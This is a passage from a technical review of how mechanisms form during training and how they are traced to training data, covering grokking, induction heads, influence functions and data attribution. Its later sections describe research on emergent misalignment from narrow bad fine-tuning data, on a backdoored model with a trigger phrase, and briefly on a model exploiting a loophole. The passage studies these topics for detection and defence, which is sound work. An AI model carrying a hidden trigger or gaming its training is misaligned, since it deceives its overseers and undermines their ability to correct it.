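The score can change abruptly even when individual heads form gradually. According to Barez and colleagues' summary of *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), many heads develop gradually in controlled settings, and their contributions add up to a sharp change in the model as a whole.

The heads can also change their function during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 language models. Function vector heads encode the task that a few examples in the prompt demonstrate, such as translating words into French. Ablations showed that performance on such tasks depends mainly on these heads, especially in larger models. Many of them started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate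 that induction helps the model learn the more complex mechanism.

Yin and Steinhardt's result is compatible with the earlier ones because they measured task performance, while Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between late and early tokens. But it makes induction heads a less likely explanation for most in-context learning in large finished models. Olsson and colleagues had warned that the mechanism could change after the window even if the score stayed the same.

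In-context learning can disappear after it emerges during training. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained models on artificial data in which a model could find the right answer either from its context or from its weights. The models first used the context and later switched to their weights, while the training loss kept falling. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed a simplified model with a gate that chooses between the two strategies. The paper derived conditions on the data under which in-context learning appears and then fades, and found similar behaviour in a full transformer.

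An early solution can also delay the one that replaces it. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* trained transformers to predict sequences in which each token depends on the previous one. The models first treated every token as equally likely, then predicted whichever tokens were common in the context, and finally switched abruptly to predicting each token from the one before it. The experiments gave evidence that the second strategy delayed the third.

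A mechanism in a checkpoint may therefore disappear by the end of training. To predict whether it will last, an analyst has to know which mechanisms training favours. Researchers have studied this most thoroughly in networks that learn to add.

### How a small network learns to add

Some networks quickly learn to get every training example right but do badly on new examples until they have trained for much longer. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside the network during the delay.

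In one experiment, researchers trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The training set contained 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent. Accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, and then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

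The network had learned to treat addition as rotation around a circle, like counting hours on a clock. For numbers modulo P, it turns each number a into an angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/P and k is a whole number called a frequency. It represents each angle by its sine and cosine, and combines two of them using a standard identity:

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c at several frequencies and adds up the results. Leaving out the weight it gives to each frequency, the formula is

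score(c) = Σₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, including zero. For the right answer, this happens at every frequency. For example, 3 + 4 modulo 5 is 2. Each step is a rotation of 72 degrees at frequency 1 and 144 degrees at frequency 2.

| Possible answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
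| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, some wrong answers still get a positive score. The second frequency cancels these out.

The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of them from its output greatly increased the loss. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70 per cent, which is strong evidence that they had found the network's real method.

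### Measuring progress before the jump

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which are numbers computed from a network's internals that track a mechanism as it forms:

- Restricted loss is the loss when the output keeps only the five frequencies. It falls as the rotation method develops.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the output lacks those frequencies. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

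| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

The network had learned the general method before its test accuracy rose. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, the memorised answers act as noise that hides the correct ones, and grokking happens during cleanup, once the general method can compete with memorisation. A tester who looked only at accuracy at epoch 9,000 would see almost no sign of the coming change.

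The restricted loss would have given someone watching the training run early warning of the jump, but they couldn't have calculated it yet, because only the finished network shows which frequencies matter. Nanda and colleagues also measured how concentrated the weights were on a few frequencies, which can be done without knowing the important frequencies in advance. That measure rose sharply only during cleanup, too late to give much warning. The sum of the squared weights fell earlier, during circuit formation, but other changes in a network could lower it too. Nanda and colleagues write that they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen.

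### Two circuits in competition

Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, and their networks did not grok without it or some other form of regularisation. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, developed a theory of why it matters. With weight decay, training minimises

L = L(data) + (α/2) × ‖θ‖²

L(data) is the ordinary loss on the training examples, ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights, and α is the strength of weight decay. Once a network gets every training example right, it can lower the first term further by becoming more confident, but this takes larger weights, which raises the second term. A circuit is efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights. When two circuits both fit the training data, the network can lower its total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

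On this theory, a network groks if a circuit that generalises is more efficient than one that memorises but takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues tested the logic in a simulation that replaced the circuits with two adjustable lookup tables. When both conditions held, the test loss fell after a delay. When they made the general table less efficient, the loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, the loss fell immediately.

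The theory also explains why the amount of data matters. A memorising circuit has to store each additional example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. A general circuit already gives the right answer for the new example and needs no change. Write P(mem) and P(gen) for the size of weights each circuit needs to reach a given confidence, and D for the number of training examples. The critical dataset size is the value of D at which

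P(mem, D) = P(gen)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that memorising takes 1 unit of weight for every 100 examples and the general method takes 12 units however many examples there are. The critical size is 1,200 examples, where both take the same weight. Training favours memorising at 600 examples, where it takes only 6 units, and the general method at 3,800, where memorising would take 38.

Varma and colleagues tested this assumption on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough correct examples that they relied almost entirely on the rotation method. To reach the same confidence, the memorising networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the others did not. In both kinds of network, the size of the weights needed for a given confidence varied considerably with the random seed.

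### Predicting behaviour that nobody had seen

The theory implied that networks that had already grokked should lose their ability to generalise if training continued on a dataset below the critical size, because memorising would become the more efficient solution. Varma and colleagues called this ungrokking. They also predicted that test accuracy would fall sharply around the critical size, and that the strength of weight decay would not affect the final accuracy.

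All of this happened. Test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero when networks trained on the full dataset were trained further on a small enough part of it. The results were nearly the same across different strengths of weight decay, and the experimenters saw the same pattern on other tasks. These networks lost their general method without seeing any new examples, whereas neural networks often forget old skills when they learn from new data.

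Varma and colleagues' second prediction was less definite. With a dataset near the critical size, both circuits might contribute to a network's output, so that test accuracy would rise late and only partway. They called this semi-grokking, and noted that their theory allows it but does not strictly require it. They trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, and at least six clearly semi-grokked. One ended with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. They suspect that many of these networks would have grokked fully with more training, so semi-grokking may often be a slow stage on the way to full grokking.

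Ungrokking is the best example here of using internals and training history together. To predict that a grokked network will lose its rotation circuit, an analyst has to know how many examples the next stage of training will use and how weight decay affects competing circuits. If she only inspected the network, she would find the complete circuit and expect it to keep working.

But the theory is incomplete. Other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, though it is slower and often harder to produce. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself also pushes toward efficient circuits, but more weakly than weight decay does. They also point out that modular addition has two separate kinds of solution with nothing in between. A language model has many circuits that each help with something, such as spelling or grammar, so it may not switch as cleanly from one solution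 to another during training. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has shown that the quantitative results from grokking apply to the main training of large language models.

### Grammar in a language model

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found an internal change that precedes a new ability in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure, and they measured it by how often the links matched those linguists had marked in newspaper articles. To measure grammatical ability, they gave the model pairs of sentences, one acceptable and one not, and checked whether it assigned the acceptable one a higher probability.

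The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The attention structure appeared abruptly at the start of this period, and grammatical accuracy began to rise soon afterwards. The order was the same in all three seeds.

Chen and colleagues then changed the training objective to influence the structure:

L = L(missing words) + λ × Σ γ(i, j)

The sum covers pairs of grammatically connected words, and γ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive λ discourages such attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds.

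| Syntactic attention | Loss on missing words | Grammatical accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Discouraging the structure throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. This is better evidence than ablating a finished model, for the same reason as with smeared keys, but "necessary" may be too strong. Guessing would score 0.50, so the models without the structure still had considerable grammatical ability, and Chen and colleagues grant that these models eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty could also have harmed grammar directly, by discouraging attention to the words the model needed.

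The structure can be used to predict roughly when a model's grammar is about to improve, but not how good it will become. Among ordinary models trained with different seeds, those with more of the structure were not better at language modelling. Forcing models to have more of it didn't improve their grammar either, and greatly increased their loss.

The last row of the table shows that a brief delay helped slightly, though the advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the delay gave the models time to learn another useful strategy, which emerged at about 6,000 steps when a penalty discouraged syntactic attention. Removing the penalty while that strategy was emerging produced worse models than removing it earlier or later. A developer who steps in at the first sign of a change could therefore do more damage than one who waits.

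### Detecting change without knowing the mechanism

Unlike the measures described so far, the local learning coefficient from singular learning theory doesn't depend on knowing what to look for. It measures how precisely a network's weights have to be set to keep its loss low.

Consider a network whose weights θ* are at a local minimum of the loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks too, and for small ε

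V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and c is a constant. Equivalently,

λ = lim (ε → 0) log[V(ε) / V(ε/2)] / log 2

For a network with one weight and loss θ², the acceptable values lie between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2ε^(1/2) and λ is 1/2. If the loss is θ⁴, it is flatter near the minimum, the volume is 2ε^(1/4), and λ is 1/4. If several weights each contribute a separate squared term, each adds 1/2 to λ, while a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. A low coefficient means that many small changes to the weights barely change the loss, and a higher one suggests that the network is using its weights for something more complex.

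Researchers can't calculate the volume for a large network, so they estimate λ by making small random moves around the weights and recording how much the loss rises. According to Barez and colleagues, these estimates change during transformer training at the same points as known developments, such as the formation of induction heads. Estimating λ for one attention head at a time in a two-layer model also separated heads with different functions. It led researchers to a previously undocumented circuit that handles common sequences of tokens even when other tokens come between them.

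The head-by-head version requires a lot of computation, and researchers have demonstrated it only on toy models. If the coefficient λ rose halfway through a large training run, the developer would know that something had changed but would need other tools to find out what it was and whether it was dangerous. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it occurred.

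### Following a feature through training

Sparse autoencoders can describe what has changed, but their features are hard to compare across checkpoints. The network may represent the same property in a different direction later in training, so an autoencoder trained on one checkpoint works less well on another. Training a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint doesn't solve this, because even two autoencoders for the same checkpoint can find different features.

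A crosscoder avoids the problem by learning one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. Write a_c(x) for the activations of checkpoint c on an input x. The crosscoder computes a single list of feature strengths from all of them, and then uses that list to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations:

f(x) = ReLU(Σ_c E_c a_c(x) + b)

â_c(x) = D_c f(x) + b_c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. E_c and D_c are tables of learned numbers for checkpoint c, and b and b_c are learned constants. Training makes the reconstructions accurate while keeping few features active at once. The features match across checkpoints because all checkpoints share the list f(x). For example, feature 12 has the same strength for a given input at every checkpoint. Column 12 of D_c gives the feature's direction, which can differ between checkpoints.

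The length of the column shows how much checkpoint c uses the feature. If a feature for exclamation marks at the water company had lengths of 0.0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 at four successive checkpoints, the analyst would conclude that it formed mainly between the second and third. If the column later points in a different direction, the network has changed how it represents exclamation marks.

Barez and colleagues review studies that followed features through the main training of language models, and report that features form in a fairly consistent order. Those for particular tokens and other surface patterns form first, followed by those for abstract meanings or for the same meaning in several languages. A feature tends to start out noisy and become coherent, and its direction keeps drifting for a while after its meaning has settled. An analyst who compares two versions of a model may therefore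 mistake a feature that has only changed direction for a new one.

The order helps set expectations, but it's too general to show when a particular feature will appear. A crosscoder also can't find a feature that hasn't yet formed in any of the checkpoints it is trained on. Researchers who train one on a complete run can see a feature's early traces only because they also have later checkpoints where the feature is clear.

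### Warning signs found in hindsight

Barez and colleagues object that in nearly all the studies showing internal changes before changes in behaviour, researchers started with a finished mechanism, derived a measure from it and applied that measure to earlier checkpoints. A developer in the middle of a run doesn't know what the finished mechanism will be, so can't derive a measure this way.

Hindsight also makes it easy to mistake a coincidence for a warning. Suppose an analyst records 200 internal measurements at 100 checkpoints, and each measurement jumps once at a random time. About ten of them will jump during the five checkpoints before any given change in behaviour, and in hindsight all ten will look like early signs of it.

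Studies that include only runs in which the change happened can't show how often a signal gives false alarms. In Monin's digit experiment, false alarms were very common when the predictor used only current measurements.

The objection applies most strongly to progress measures and the local learning coefficient. It applies less to smeared keys, since the hypothesis about induction heads implied what the altered models would do. It hardly applies to ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues predicted from their theory before testing for it. But in both cases researchers predicted the effect of a change they made themselves, which is easier than predicting when an unplanned change will occur in an ordinary run.

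Some studies from 2026 made forecasts that could be proved wrong. Lyu, Zhao and Qin recorded their prediction of which loophole a model would exploit before they trained it, but they used no internal measurements. Monin used measurements of weights and gradients and tested the predictor on new runs, but the measurements added only modestly to what the networks' outputs already showed. Neither study followed a known mechanism as it formed. Barez and colleagues describe the forecasting of safety-relevant capability transitions as underdeveloped.

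Biderman and colleagues, who made Pythia, give an older example of why it helps to state a prediction first. Before their experiments, they predicted that models would memorise more of the text that comes late in training. Their first results did not support this, and because they had already stated the prediction, they could not quietly drop the failure. Better methods later confirmed the prediction.

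Modular addition would be a good task for testing an early warning of grokking. Researchers could choose a measure and an alarm threshold using one set of runs, then apply both to runs with new seeds while those networks were still training. Some of the new runs should use datasets well below the critical size. Those networks should never grok, so any alarm would be false.

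## Can a mechanism be traced to the training data that produced it?

Researchers can trace at least one mechanism, the induction head, to the kinds of text that make it form sooner, but they have not found a small set of documents that is necessary for it to form. The evidence is weaker for more complicated behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests.

The most direct way to find out what a training example contributed is to retrain the model without it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computation, since every example would need its own training run. Researchers instead estimate the result with influence functions, which the statistician Frank Hampel introduced in 1974 and others later adapted to neural networks.

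### Deriving the influence function

Let L(z, θ) be the loss of a model with weights θ on a training example z, and let R(θ) be the average loss over all N examples. Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise R.

1. Give one example slightly more weight. Training now minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where ε is a small number. Each example makes up 1/N of the average, so setting ε to −1/N removes z.
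2. Work out how far the minimum moves. Call the move Δθ. The slope is zero at any minimum, so R had a slope of zero at θ̂. After a small move, its slope is roughly HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction. At the new minimum, this has to cancel the slope that the extra weight adds:

HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δθ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

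3. Apply the chain rule. Let f be any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights. It changes by roughly its own slope times the move. Dividing by ε gives the influence of z on f:

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive influence means that more weight on z would raise f.

Suppose the water company predicts how many hours a repair will take by multiplying the length of the broken pipe, x, by a single weight θ. The loss is half the squared error, ½(θx − y)², where y is the actual time. Its slope with respect to θ is x(θx − y). With the four repairs below, the best weight is 2.

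| Repair | Metres (x) | Hours (y) | Slope of the loss at θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | −2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The Hessian is the average of x², which is 2.5. The influence of repair 3 on the weight is therefore −(1/2.5) × (−2) = 0.8. Let f be the predicted time for a 5-metre repair, which is 5θ, or 10 hours. Its slope is 5, so the influence of repair 3 on f is 5 × 0.8 = 4. To estimate the effect of removing the repair, we multiply this influence by −1/4. The result is −1, so the estimated prediction is 10 − 1 = 9 hours.

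Retraining on the other three repairs gives 8.3 hours. The estimated change has the right direction but is too small, because the estimate is accurate only for small changes to the data and this one removes a quarter of it. If the company had 100 copies of each repair and removed one copy of repair 3, the estimated and true changes would both be 0.0100 hours to four decimal places.

### Why large networks need approximations

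The Hessian of a large network is far too big to compute. A single layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs has about 590,000 weights, so its Hessian has about 348 billion entries, and the formula requires inverting that matrix.

The usual substitute is EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately and replaces the layer's Hessian with two small tables:

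H ≈ A ⊗ S, so H⁻¹ ≈ A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹

A describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and S does the same for the slopes of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one table by every entry of the other. In the example, each table has only about 590,000 entries. The shortcut assumes that the inputs and the slopes are independent, which is often inaccurate. EK-FAC therefore keeps the directions of curvature that the two tables imply, but remeasures the curvature along each direction from real gradients.

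The derivation of influence functions assumes that training has reached a single lowest point, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. A neural network has many low points, and training usually stops before it reaches any of them. EK-FAC doesn't fix this deeper problem. *TRAK* (2023) reports that influence functions are accurate for linear models but can perform poorly on deep networks. It tests them by training 100 to 500 models on random subsets of the data and comparing the actual results with the predicted ones. An influence score for a large network is therefore best treated as a guess to be checked by retraining.

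### From an output to an attention head

Most research on influence functions has used the loss on a particular output as f, but the derivation works for any smooth quantity, including one measured inside the network. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) used this to trace attention heads in language models to their training text.

For an induction head, they measured f on random sequences that repeat. In A B C A B, f is how strongly the head's output favours C. They also limited the calculation to the weights of that one head:

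I(z, f) = −∇f(θₕ)ᵀ Ĥₕ⁻¹ ∇L(z, θₕ)

Here θₕ is the head's weights and Ĥₕ is the EK-FAC estimate of their Hessian. The score is high if training on z would push these weights in a direction that makes the head better at induction.

The researchers trained the four smallest Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million weights, and saved checkpoints often. For each model they chose a window of 800 to 1,200 training steps in which the strongest induction head formed. They scored every text in the window (1,024,000 for the smallest model) because a sample might have missed rare but important ones.

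They then selected roughly the top tenth of the texts and retrained the models with the original seeds and data order. In one set of runs, they ignored the gradients from the selected texts, which amounts to deleting them. In another, they inserted extra copies. As controls, they deleted or added the same number of random texts.

Deleting the high-influence texts weakened the induction heads or delayed their formation, and duplicating those texts made the heads form sooner. The random changes had little effect. The same was true of previous-token heads, which carry out the first step of the induction circuit.

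In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the selected texts affected when the induction heads formed rather than whether they did, since the altered models eventually reached similar induction scores. The score still rose even when the experimenters ignored 95 per cent of the texts in part of the window. These results don't support the paper's claim that the selected texts are necessary for the circuit to develop. The top 10 per cent of texts account for up to half of the total positive influence, but models learn the same thing more slowly from the rest.

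The influential texts were also spread evenly through training, although the heads formed abruptly. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the high-influence texts from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with high-influence texts from earlier or later in the run. Texts from every period worked better than random ones by more than three standard errors. This suggests that evidence for induction accumulates steadily until the head forms, and that no special batch of data triggers it.

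### Repetitive text

Many of the highest-ranked texts look like rubbish. They include XML files with almost identical blocks of letters for each colour setting, LaTeX mathematics, database rows, and the string "Aczg" repeated many times. Such repetitive text gives an induction head a strong training signal.

As a stricter control, the researchers added texts that had the same repeated two-token and three-token sequences as the texts with high influence scores, and that matched them on other properties such as subject area. The control texts helped less than the high-influence texts, so short repeated phrases don't fully explain the effect.

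The researchers then tried to use their findings to design training data. They gave 2,000 of the smallest model's most influential texts to another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which extracted about 900 patterns and wrote programs to generate new examples of them. They inserted between 10,000 and 100,000 generated texts into each model's training data. The table shows the induction score at the end of the window.

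| Model | Source of the patterns | Ordinary training | With generated text | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million weights | 14-million model | 0.432 | 0.485 | 12.3% |
| 31 million | 14-million model | 0.472 | 0.523 | 10.8% |
| 70 million | 14-million model | 0.304 | 0.352 | 15.8% |
| 160 million | 14-million model | 0.508 | 0.558 | 9.8% |
| 160 million | 160-million model | 0.508 | 0.521 | 2.6% |

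Patterns from the smallest model helped the largest one more than its own patterns did. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the same kinds of structure drive induction at every size, so developers could use a small model to find useful data with less compute. The result could also mean that the attribution was less accurate for the larger model.

Attribution to a single head can miss a mechanism that moves to other heads, and there is some reason to suspect that this happens. In the 160-million-parameter model, changing the training data lowered one head's induction score by 0.26 while other heads' scores rose. In the 14-million-parameter model, it moved the heads' scores by at most about 0.1, mostly in the same direction.

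The method also leaves out indirect effects, because the formula uses only the induction head's own weights. A text that mainly helps the previous-token head could therefore get a low score, even though the circuit depends on that head.

### The link to in-context learning

When the experimenters deleted the high-influence texts, the induction heads weakened and in-context learning got worse at about the same time. Duplicating the texts had the opposite effects, also at about the same time. The experimenters measured in-context learning much as Olsson and colleagues had.

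Chen and colleagues call this direct causal evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning. But they changed the training text, not the heads, and repetitive text might also train other components to use context. They acknowledge that something else could be responsible for both changes. Their result is more convincing alongside the earlier experiment with smeared keys, which changed the architecture, so a side effect of repetitive text can't explain its result.

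Computing the scores took 11.6 hours on one A100 graphics processor for the model with 14 million weights and 47.3 hours for the one with 160 million. The researchers also scored texts for OLMo-2, a family of larger open models, which took 384 hours for a model with 7 billion weights. The top texts for OLMo-2 had more abstract repetition, such as lists of similar phrases and tables of monthly figures. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the causal evidence only covers models with up to 160 million weights.

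### From a head to a concept

Induction heads suit this method because researchers know what they do and how to measure them. But nobody knows the circuits behind most traits that worry safety researchers, such as a tendency to flatter. An analyst could use influence functions to look for the training texts that contributed to one flattering answer, but these functions often pick out texts that share the answer's wording instead of its attitude.

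Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a direction in the model's activations:

f(θ) = v · a(x, θ)

Here a(x, θ) is the activations at one layer on an input x, and v is a direction that tracks the trait, such as a probe or an autoencoder feature. In this work, v was usually a persona vector, a direction associated with a character trait.

They tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on four datasets: biased opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code and wrong answers to school math problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked, and fine-tuned again. A language model then rated how "evil" or sycophantic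 the new model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

They compared four ways to rank the examples. The last two take little compute and don't use the Hessian or calculate how changing the weights would affect the activations.

| Method | Score for a training example | Seconds per 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Estimated effect on the loss for a chosen answer | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | Estimated effect on activation along v | 1,170 |
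| Projection Difference | Activation along v for the example's answer, minus that for the model's own answer | 142 |
| Vector Filter | Activation along v for the example | 57 |

The times for the first two methods leave out estimating the inverse Hessian, so the real difference in cost is larger.

For the "evil" trait in Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. The strongest effect came from the insecure-code dataset. Kowal and colleagues report an "evil" score of about 10 after training on only the most influential part of that dataset, compared with about 1 after training on all of it.

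The low-compute methods did well when the harmful training data resembled the behaviour being measured, as with biased opinions and medical advice. They were much less reliable on mathematics, where Vector Filter sometimes failed entirely to find the harmful examples. A wrong sum doesn't resemble a trait such as evil, so a method that checks only for resemblance can miss the effect of training on it.

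But the methods that needed more compute weren't always better. For sycophancy in Qwen, Projection Difference did best on the opinions and medical advice. The researchers also tested the methods on an older Qwen model, using a real dataset of conversations written by volunteers. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 38 for following instructions and about 0.5 for "evil". Fine-tuning on the full dataset raised these to 67 and about 2.3. Vector Filter gave the best result of any method. With only the 5 per cent of examples it ranked as safest, the model also reached 67 for following instructions, but only 0.8 for "evil".

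The methods often disagreed about which examples mattered. On three of the four synthetic datasets, scores from Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45. Two rankings can therefore both improve a model while disagreeing about individual examples. A successful filtering test supports the ranking as a whole, but it's weak evidence that any particular example caused the behaviour.

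In a small experiment, Kowal and colleagues also found harmful data without knowing what the harm was. They trained a model with 33 million weights to misbehave when it saw a trigger phrase, and used crosscoders to find features that had appeared during this training. They then found the examples with the trigger by ranking the data by its influence on these features, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946 (1 is perfect). However, they needed the data and copies of the model from before and after the tampering.

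### From a concept to a policy

A decision such as whether to refuse a request may depend on many features at once. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) builds a simple model of the decision, then traces changes in that simple model to the training data.

They studied refusals in a Llama model with 3 billion weights. They selected 75 autoencoder features that were more active on harmful prompts than harmless ones, or the reverse. They then fitted a weighted sum of the features to how likely the model was to begin its answer with "I can't". The fitted weights, which they call a symbolic policy, are

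W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

X contains the activity of each feature on each prompt, Y contains the log probability of "I can't", and λ keeps the weights from becoming too large.

To score a training example, the researchers took one training step on it and measured how X and Y changed across the evaluation prompts. They then calculated the resulting change in W. This separates the example's effect on which features a prompt activates from its effect on how likely the model is to refuse when the features stay the same.

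On an even mix of harmful and harmless prompts, the policy predicted refusals with 69.6 per cent accuracy, only slightly better than the 68.0 per cent achieved by always predicting the more common outcome. On harmful prompts that the model refused half the time, the gap was wider, at 63.9 per cent against 50. The policy therefore misses much of what determines a refusal, and so does the attribution.

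The method did suggest some side effects of training. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog made the policy weigh violent scenes more heavily towards refusing, as you'd expect. It also affected features for descriptions of religious groups, and made requests about copyright permission count slightly more towards answering.

To see if such findings could improve training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 200 examples, half refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers. They compared the result with fine-tuning on two filtered versions of the same data. For one, an automatic rule removed 86 examples whose influence didn't match their label. For the other, people reviewed the refusals that the method flagged and removed 34. Another language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 200 test prompts.

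| Training | Accuracy | Refusals that were justified | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 94.9% | 74% |
| All 200 examples | 79.5% | 71.9% | 97% |
| 86 removed automatically | 80.0% | 72.7% | 96% |
| 34 removed after review | 84.0% | 77.4% | 96% |

The reviewed version was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the version trained on everything, a difference of nine prompts. The automatic rule improved accuracy by one prompt. Neither version was as accurate as the original model, although both refused far more harmful requests.

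The reviewed version may have improved simply because it had less training in refusing. All 34 removed examples were refusals, and the model might have refused fewer harmless requests whichever refusals the reviewers had removed. A control that removed 34 random refusals would have tested this. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they need such a control, as well as more seeds and separate test prompts.

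The method would also need a lot of compute on a large dataset. Scoring 200 examples against 5,000 evaluation prompts takes about a million model runs. Smaller evaluation sets would need fewer runs, but the ranking of the policy's weights became unstable with 2,000 prompts.

### What does attribution estimate?

Researchers disagree about what it means for an example to have contributed to a model. Write D for the training data, s for the random seed and T(D, s) for the weights that training produces. One meaning concerns the average over many training runs:

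average over s of [f(T(D without z, s)) − f(T(D, s))]

The other concerns one particular run, with seed s₀:

f(T(D without z, s₀)) − f(T(D, s₀))

Suppose that at the water company, 13 of 20 networks learn the punctuation rule when trained on the full archive, but 8 of 20 learn it when trained without a certain batch of emails. In the first sense, the batch makes the rule 25 percentage points more likely. But network A, which relies on the content, might do so with or without the batch. In that case, the batch contributed nothing, in the second sense, to which rule A learned.

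The usual derivation of influence functions hides this difference because it assumes that training always reaches the same lowest point, in which case the seed wouldn't matter and the two meanings would agree. For real networks, *f-INE* (2025) reports that the scores from several common methods vary considerably with the seed and the order of the data. A developer who deletes examples that seemed unimportant in one run may therefore harm the next model.

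Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue for predicting how the data affect the whole range of models that training could produce. A training example might make outcomes more varied without changing their average, so looking only at the average can miss its effect. They also derive influence functions from this approach without assuming that the training loss has a single lowest point, which better justifies using them for neural networks. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), however, argues that influence functions match the average over training runs only under conditions that often fail in practice, and that they ignore when the model saw each example.

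*MathaMAGICal* (2026) uses the second meaning. Its retraining checks continue from a saved state of the original run with the data in the same order, and it warns that the resulting rankings may not carry over to another seed.

An early experiment, reported in *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, took the second meaning more literally by recording how much each example changed each weight during one training run. The records took up 882 gigabytes for a model with 12.2 million weights. The experimenters used them to find a neuron whose weights changed sharply on texts containing "war". Silencing the neuron changed the prediction in 56 per cent of the sampled cases where the model predicted "war" before or after the silencing. The experimenters couldn't find it from activations alone, but their own method did badly on neurons in early layers.

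The better meaning depends on the decision. A developer choosing data for a new model needs to know what usually happens, while an investigator explaining a particular model's behaviour needs to know what happened in that model's training run. Chen and colleagues tested the second meaning, since they retrained with the original seed and data order. Encouragingly, the top-ranked texts overlapped heavily when they varied the seed in their procedure. But testing the first meaning would need a different measure, because the head they studied may do something different in a model trained from new starting weights.

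### When the internal measure is wrong

Influence scores inherit any error in f. Suppose an analyst measures f + e, where f is the mechanism she cares about and e is an error that also depends on the weights. The formula then gives

I(z, f + e) = I(z, f) + I(z, e)

For example, a probe for urgency at the water company might respond partly to exclamation marks. Emails full of exclamation marks would then score highly as sources of what the network learned about urgency, even if it learned nothing about burst mains from them.

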